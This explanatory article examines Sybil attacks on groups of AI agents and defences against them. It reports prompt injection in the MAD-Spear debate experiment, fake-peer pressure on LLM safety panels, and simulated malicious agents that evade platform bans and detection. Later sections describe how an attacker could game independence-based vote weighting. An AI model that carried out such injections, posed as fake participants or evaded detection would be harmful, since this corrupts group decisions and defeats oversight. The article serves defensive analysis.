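Hu and Qu calculated that the panel would still have raised a false alarm 100% of the time if each model had erred at its new rate but independently of the others. A majority vote corrects errors only if most voters are usually right. The message caused the failure by pushing every agent in the same direction, as the broadcast about the free server did.

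When the peers disagreed with them, models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel missed 7.7% of harmful texts when the peers gave the wrong answer, compared with 6.3% when they were silent. Fake agents could therefore get a panel like this to block harmless material far more easily than to approve harmful material. A message from a supposed senior reviewer was more effective than the peers were at getting harmful text approved, although two of the six models ignored it completely.

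The six models were fairly small and dated from 2023 to 2025. A smaller test of OpenAI models used about 40 harmless texts from each of three collections. GPT-3.5 Turbo always gave in, GPT-4.1 mini gave in 8% to 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini gave in 12% to 58% of the time, so newer models are not reliably more resistant.

### A debate with invented participants

In all of these conformity experiments except the simulated social networks, the peers were text that the researchers had written. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) came closer to a real Sybil attack by testing agents that debated a problem over several rounds. Cui and Du planted instructions in material that one of the four agents read, and that agent then posed as additional participants who all supported a wrong answer.

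The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a test of logical fallacies. The fault-tolerance rule allows one faulty agent in four, but it assumes that each member counts only once. The attack was still disruptive when one agent in six was compromised.

The maths result probably overstates the effect of the invented participants. The compromised agent ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, while the group also included agents running a weaker model from the company Moonshot. Without an attack, the mixed group averaged 93% on the maths problems, which Cui and Du describe as about 56% better than four Moonshot agents. If they mean a relative improvement, the four Moonshot agents averaged about 60%. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from losing the group's best member. The scores are also all multiples of one fifteenth,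 so each set may have had as few as 15 questions.

A group of identical agents running an older Qwen model fell from 94% to 78% on the logical fallacies test, a much smaller loss than the mixed group's. That fits the voting arithmetic, in which a few fakes can find it harder to outvote identical agents. But the two groups ran different models, so the comparison doesn't establish that being identical protected the agents.

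### Ghost cars and invented rivals

Fake identities can also mislead a system that never holds a vote. For example, the "ghost riders" mentioned earlier were fake vehicles that misled navigation apps. Franklin and colleagues take this example from studies by Sinai and colleagues (2014) and Wang and colleagues (2018).

Suppose an app estimates the speed on a road by averaging reports from its users' phones. Two real cars are travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, and an attacker adds eight fake users that report 10. The average drops to 20, so the app sends other drivers elsewhere. With 100 real cars on the road, the same eight fake users would lower the average only to about 56. Faking a traffic jam on a busy road therefore takes many more fake users than on a quiet road, where there are few drivers to divert.

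The ghosts don't take up any space on the road, so the real drivers cause the jam by following the app's advice. Agents that book deliveries or plan routes could be fooled in the same way.

Fake sellers can make a market look competitive. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe how one party could pose as many independent agents to evade competition enforcement and reputation systems. Suppose a buyer's agent collects quotes from six sellers, all controlled by one party. The quotes range from $100 to $110, so $100 looks like a good price even if the price in a competitive market would have been $80. A single honest rival could undercut them, unless the fakes had used false reviews to ruin its reputation.

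Investigators might mistake this for tacit collusion, even though a single seller would have no rivals to collude with. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) examines a related fraud, in which one language-model agent runs many seller identities and words each fraudulent listing differently. The different wording makes it harder for a buyer to see that the listings have one source.

### A hundred malicious accounts

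Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated larger groups of malicious agents. In one experiment, 100 malicious agents tried to spread misinformation among 900 ordinary agents on a social network. In a similar experiment, fake buyers helped dishonest sellers in an online shop. All the agents ran a small Qwen model. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and measured harm by what the ordinary agents did, such as liking false posts or buying from dishonest sellers.

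Spreading the same amount of activity over more accounts made it more effective. One very active malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten clearly increased it, though each extra account added less as the groups grew. Ren and colleagues think a single agent mostly promoted the kind of content it preferred, whereas a group promoted a wider range.

Groups without a leader did more harm than groups in which one agent assigned the tasks. The leaderless agents could recognise one another's posts, share lessons and decide for themselves what to promote. Ren and colleagues attribute the leaderless groups' success to more varied behaviour, so too much similarity seems to have held the attackers back.

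The malicious agents also adapted. When the platform put warnings on their posts, they wrote new, subtler posts. When it banned some of them, the survivors behaved more like ordinary users. The accuracy of the program that identified malicious agents fell from about 95% to 91%. Even 95% is a modest result, because 90% of the agents were harmless at the start, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about 90% of the time.

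These results may not apply to people, who might be more suspicious than users simulated by a small model. Language-model agents on a real platform might resemble the simulated users more closely than people do.

### Many real agents with one owner

An attacker can sometimes sway a group's decision without fake identities, because if each agent gets one ballot, whoever can afford to run the most agents has the most power. Suppose 100 agents vote on the rules of a shared marketplace, and one company openly runs 60 of them. Every agent is real and does real work, but the company can decide every vote.

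Honest ratings can cause the same problem. If a large firm's 1,000 purchasing agents all buy from one supplier and truthfully report on-time delivery, another buyer sees 1,000 good reviews. But those reviews reflect one firm's contract, and perhaps a level of service that smaller customers don't get.

Agents with different owners can also act as a bloc if they run the same model. Seven perfect copies contribute only one independent judgement, even if seven unrelated companies own them. Unlike the fake agents in a Sybil attack, these agents have no single controller, so they can't coordinate when to lie. But anyone who counts their votes as seven independent opinions will still be far too confident in the result.

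Checking that each agent is genuine therefore isn't enough, because all 60 of the company's agents would pass, and so would the seven copies.

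## How can a system resist fake agents?

The most direct defence against fake agents is an authority that gives every participant exactly one identity. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that without such an authority, one participant can pose as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic in a large network.

In Douceur's model, computers exchange messages over a network, and each sees only the identities that the others present. To find out whether two identities have different owners, a computer can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on other identities to vouch for them. He removed the authority and showed how the other two methods fail.

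A useful test has to demand something that one computer can't do twice over, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. The argument then has four steps:

1. The weakest honest computer has to be able to pass. An attacker with 50 times its resources can therefore pass as 50 identities.
2. Every identity has to take the test at the same moment. If they take turns, one computer can pass for one identity and then use the same hardware for the next, without limit.
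3. Vouching multiplies any fakes that get through. If the network accepts anyone whom five accepted identities vouch for, then five attackers, or one that can pass as five, can admit as many fakes as they like.
4. Honest members have to run their tests at the same time as one another. Suppose 100 members test at different times and five vouchers are enough. Even the weakest computer can present one identity to the first five members, another to the next five and so on, and end up with 20.

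A network without an authority therefore needs members with nearly equal resources, who all test every identity at once and require more members to vouch for an identity than there are attackers. Douceur judges that no large network can meet these conditions, but his proof does not show this. His judgement is hard to dispute for AI agents, since their owners may have anything from a laptop to a data centre.

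Some of these networks can tolerate a few fakes, so the result doesn't mean that all of them will fail. But if each attacker can present ten identities, a network that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can tolerate only one attacker in every 30 members.

Designers may also rely on an authority without noticing. Douceur describes a storage network that derived each computer's identity partly from its internet address. The network therefore depended on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change they made for unrelated reasons could have weakened its security.

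### What an extra identity costs

Most defences make extra identities expensive, and honest users usually pay something too.

| Defence | Cost of an extra identity to an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Certified identity | A forged document or a corrupt official | A manual check and some loss of privacy |
| Proof of work | Computing time | Computing time, often on slower hardware |
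| Deposit or stake | Money, at risk if someone spots the fake | The same amount of money |
| Limits from a social graph | A real member who trusts the fake | Finding members who will vouch |
| One account per person | Another person's credential | Proving that one is a unique person |

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only one of these defenses with the potential to eliminate the attack. But Douceur gave no method to ensure each participant gets only one certificate. In practice someone has to check manually or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The certifying authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

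Instead of relying on an official, proof of work requires a computer to solve a puzzle by trial and error for each new identity. If the puzzle takes an honest user's phone an hour, an attacker with hardware a thousand times faster can create a thousand identities in the same time. The attacker can then keep those identities without further work unless the system keeps setting new puzzles.

A social graph is a map of who trusts whom. An attacker can link its fakes to one another freely, but can connect them to everyone else only if real members trust them. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues designed a system that collects votes along these links, each of which can carry only a limited number. With high probability, the fakes can cast no more votes than they have links to honest members. An attacker that fools five people gets about five votes, whether it has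 ten fakes or 10,000. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet may be unable to vote. This defence would also be weak among agents that accept every contact request, because the attacker could have as many links as it wanted.

### The price of a vote

Suppose 100 honest agents vote on the rules of a marketplace that requires a $50 deposit for each identity. If all 100 oppose the attacker, it needs 101 fake agents to win, which cost $5,050 in deposits. If 45 agree with the attacker and the other 55 oppose it, it needs only 11 fakes, which cost $550. The cost of winning depends on the margin among the honest agents, so having many voters gives little protection when they are closely divided.

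Even these figures overstate the attacker's cost if the marketplace returns the deposits. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $5,050 for a month costs about $42. Deposits deter attackers much more if the marketplace keeps them after catching a fake. Suppose it catches the whole group 30% of the time, and control of the vote is worth $10,000. To make the attack unprofitable, the deposit per agent would have to be about $330 if the attacker needs 101 fakes, and about $3,030 if it needs 11. Many small businesses could not afford a deposit as large as $3,030.

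The marketplace could instead give each participant votes in proportion to the money it deposits. An attacker with $5,050 would then have the same power under one name as under 101, so fake identities would be pointless. But the richest participant could control the vote under its own name.

### Rules that make fakes pointless

Stake-weighted voting is one of several rules that remove the reason to create fake agents, so nobody has to detect them. Removing that reason is hard in reputation systems. According to the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a reputation system is vulnerable to fakes if it is symmetric, meaning that scores would stay the same if members swapped names.

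To see why, suppose scores depend only on who has rated whom. An attacker can create a fake counterpart for every member and copy all the ratings between them. The counterpart of the best-rated member then has the same position among the fakes as the original has among the real members, so the system has to give both the same score.

A system can avoid this result by measuring reputation from the viewpoint of one trusted member. Suppose Ann scores others by the hours of work they have done for her, directly or through a chain of other people, and the score for a chain is the smallest number of hours in any of its links. An attacker that has done ten hours of work for Ann scores 10. It then creates 100 fakes that each claim to have done ten hours of work for the attacker. No fake scores more than 10, so none outranks the attacker. But together they score 1,000, and each can use the same ten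 hours of work to ask for help.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two tests of resistance to fakes. Cheng and Friedman's test looks at each fake separately, while a stricter test compares the fakes' total gain with the attacker's real work. Scoring by maximum flow, the general version of Ann's rule, passes the first test but fails the second. Stannat and colleagues propose conditions for passing the second, but warn that resisting fakes often makes a system worse at rewarding cooperation. If Ann discounts reports from strangers, for example, she also discounts the honest work that strangers have done.

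Auctions involve a similar sacrifice. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied auctions where buyers can bid on combinations of goods. In the standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, each winner pays an amount equal to the value the other bidders lose because of that winner's participation. Every bidder does best by bidding honestly if nobody can use false names.

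Suppose two servers are for sale. Agent A values each at $7, and agent B wants only the pair, which it values at $12. If A bids under one name, it wins both and pays $12, the value B loses by not getting the pair. If A instead uses two names and bids $7 for one server under each, it wins both for a total of $10. Each name pays $5, which is the $12 that B would have gained minus the $7 that the other name gains.

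False names can also send goods to the wrong buyer. Suppose the pair is worth only $8 to A, but A bids $12 for one server under each of its two names. Each name then pays 12 − 12 = 0, so A gets both servers free, although B values them more. The trick is risky because if a third agent unexpectedly bid $20 for the pair, A would pay $16 for servers it values at $8.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both remove any gain from using false names and always give the goods to the buyers who value them most. One safe option is to sell both servers as a single lot, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. But if two different agents each valued one server at $7, the lot would go to B, who values it at $12, when splitting it would have produced $14 of value. The design in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000) did better in simulations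 but doesn't guarantee the best allocation either. The standard auction is safe in some markets, such as one for identical hours of computing time in which each extra hour is worth no more to a buyer than the one before.

Resisting fake agents requires the greatest sacrifice in voting. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) examines rules that treat all options equally and under which nobody gains by abstaining or casting extra votes. With two options, the best such rule picks the option that everyone prefers, if there is one, and otherwise flips a fair coin, so a single dissenter among a thousand voters is enough to make the result random.

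Voting rules work much better when every extra vote costs something. With two options, one such rule removes the incentive to cast extra votes, and its chance of picking the majority's choice approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, also considered combining rules with other defences the most promising approach. They noted that websites are reluctant to adopt heavy checks because they want as many users as possible.

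*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer) assumes that some false names will get through. A designer can limit their number, for example with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block software, though these help little when the legitimate voters are also software. The designer can then estimate how far to trust the result.

### Counting principals

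One person may lawfully run many agents, so a marketplace can't treat a second agent as evidence of fraud. It makes more sense to count votes and reputation by principal, meaning the person or company behind an agent, than by agent. Reid and colleagues suggest binding each agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. If agents were bound to companies too, a firm that runs 60 of 100 agents could not decide every vote. It would have one vote in 41 if the other 40 agents had 40 different owners.

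Giving each principal one vote lets an attacker multiply principals instead of agents. A firm could set up 60 subsidiaries and register one agent to each, so whoever keeps the register would have to trace ownership. One vote per principal is also wrong for some purposes. The operator of a server that is about to overload needs to know how many agents are sending requests, whoever owns them.

By August 2026, according to Reid and colleagues, developers had the technical parts of such a system but no widely trusted organisation to run it:

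- *Signed web requests.* Under schemes such as Web Bot Auth, an agent can identify itself to the websites it visits, but many sites don't require it to.
- *Portable credentials.* A decentralised identifier is a name whose holder can prove control of it without a central register. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, for example that an agent acts for a certain company. Both are mature standards.
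- *Payments.* Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. The shop and the banks involved can see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period.

How far a signed statement can be trusted depends on who signed it. Reid and colleagues compare agents today to websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. Almost every website now has such a certificate, but no equivalent issuer exists for agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no one to certify them.

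Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central body knows who relies on it. Current systems avoid this problem by issuing credentials that expire quickly, but these don't suit agents that run for months.

Reputation systems for agents are at an even earlier stage. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is building a shared registry that records how accurate and punctual agents are. But the scores come from other agents' reports, so fake agents could inflate them. Language models that summarise such reports also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no working reputation system that solved both problems.

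### Proof of a person

Binding agents to people works only if each person has one identity. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed proving this with a personhood credential, which shows an online service that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties: a user, an issuer and a service provider. The issuer checks that the user is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. One existing scheme does this by scanning the user's iris. The user then sends the service provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user holds a valid credential without revealing anything else.

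The credential can also produce a different fixed pseudonym for each service. A marketplace would then recognise a second account from the same person, but two marketplaces couldn't track that person by comparing their records. In principle, someone could use one credential to authorise several agents, and the marketplace would know that they share an owner without knowing who the owner is.

This approach raises serious privacy concerns. The issuer must keep some record of each person to recognise anyone who asks for a second credential. If that record comes from an iris scan and leaks, the person can't change their iris. Linking agents to owners also exposes information about honest users. Anyone who can see which purchasing agents share an owner may be able to work out what a company is planning to build.

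Some people have no identity papers or live far from a scanner, and others will refuse to be scanned. Stricter checks exclude a larger number of honest people. This matters more if agents become the normal way to book a doctor or apply for a job, because a person without a credential might then lose access to many essential services, not just one website.

People can also sell or rent out their credentials. If 101 of them each accept $20, an attacker can win the marketplace vote for $2,020 and has no deposits to lose. The cryptography that keeps honest users anonymous makes these trades harder to detect. A service could demand more information to catch the sellers, but that would weaken everyone's privacy.

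Issuers may fail to limit each person to one identity. If three issuers each allow one credential per person, anyone who enrols with all three has three identities, unless the issuers compare records. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for any number of invented people. An attacker would therefore gain the most by compromising the authority that Douceur's result shows is needed.

Finally, an attacker who hijacks genuine agents with hidden instructions may not need fake identities, because those agents still carry their owners' credentials and pass every identity check.

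### Real people with the same agent

Even if all these problems were solved, verified people could still send agents that run the same model. If 1,000 such agents were as alike as the copies in the prediction market that Begin and colleagues studied, their votes would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

Mixing models would help somewhat, but in an open network no single organisation can require it. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody in such a network can verify how many agents rely on the same model. A credential could state which model an agent runs, if someone trustworthy confirmed it. Publishing this would also help attackers, who could look up the most common model and tailor a message to it. A register that only the vote's organiser could read would reduce this risk.

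### Weighting votes by independence

An organiser could also measure how independently agents behave and give less weight to those that behave alike. For example, it could give each group of similar agents as many votes as the group's effective number of agents, and divide those votes equally among the members.

Suppose 60 agents run one model and their votes have a correlation of 0.7, while three other agents vote independently of them and of each other. The 60 count as about 1.4 votes. Their share of the vote falls from 95% to 32%, and adding another thousand copies would hardly change it. The same rule would weaken a simple Sybil attack, because fakes that always vote alike would count as one vote in total.

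The weights are only as reliable as the measurements. With 100 past questions, the estimated correlation between two unrelated agents is typically off by about 0.1. An error that size matters because even a weak correlation greatly reduces the weight of a large group. Several hundred questions would give a better estimate, but the agents' owners might switch to a new model before the organiser had collected that many.

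Penalising agents whose raw votes correlate would also penalise accurate agents for agreeing and reward those that often disagree for no good reason. Using correlations between errors instead avoids this, but it requires questions with known answers, which many group decisions don't have. Jo and colleagues showed that the result also depends heavily on how the organiser allows for hard questions.

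An attacker can manipulate the weights by making its fakes look independent. It could have 40 fakes answer routine questions correctly 80% of the time, each making mistakes at random. Their errors would be almost uncorrelated, so they would get close to 40 full votes, which the attacker could then cast together on the one question it cared about. Building this record would take time and perhaps money, but would be easy to automate.

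The attacker can also use fakes to take weight away from an honest agent. Suppose nine fakes copy everything that agent does. The organiser now sees ten perfectly correlated agents and gives them one vote between them, so the honest agent's weight falls from 1 to 0.1. In an important vote, the nine fakes can then switch sides and outvote it with their combined weight of 0.9. Keeping votes secret until the count would make this much harder, since the fakes would have nothing to copy.

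To rule out this second trick, the organiser could set the weights before seeing any votes, for example from a social graph, and make sure that adding identities never lowers anyone else's weight. For a numerical question, such as a forecast or a rating, the organiser could then take the weighted median, the answer with half the total weight on each side. Under these conditions nobody gains by using false names. But because the weights don't depend on how agents vote, they also don't reflect how alike the agents are, so a thousand copies of one model with a thousand trusted owners would again count as a thousand independent opinions.
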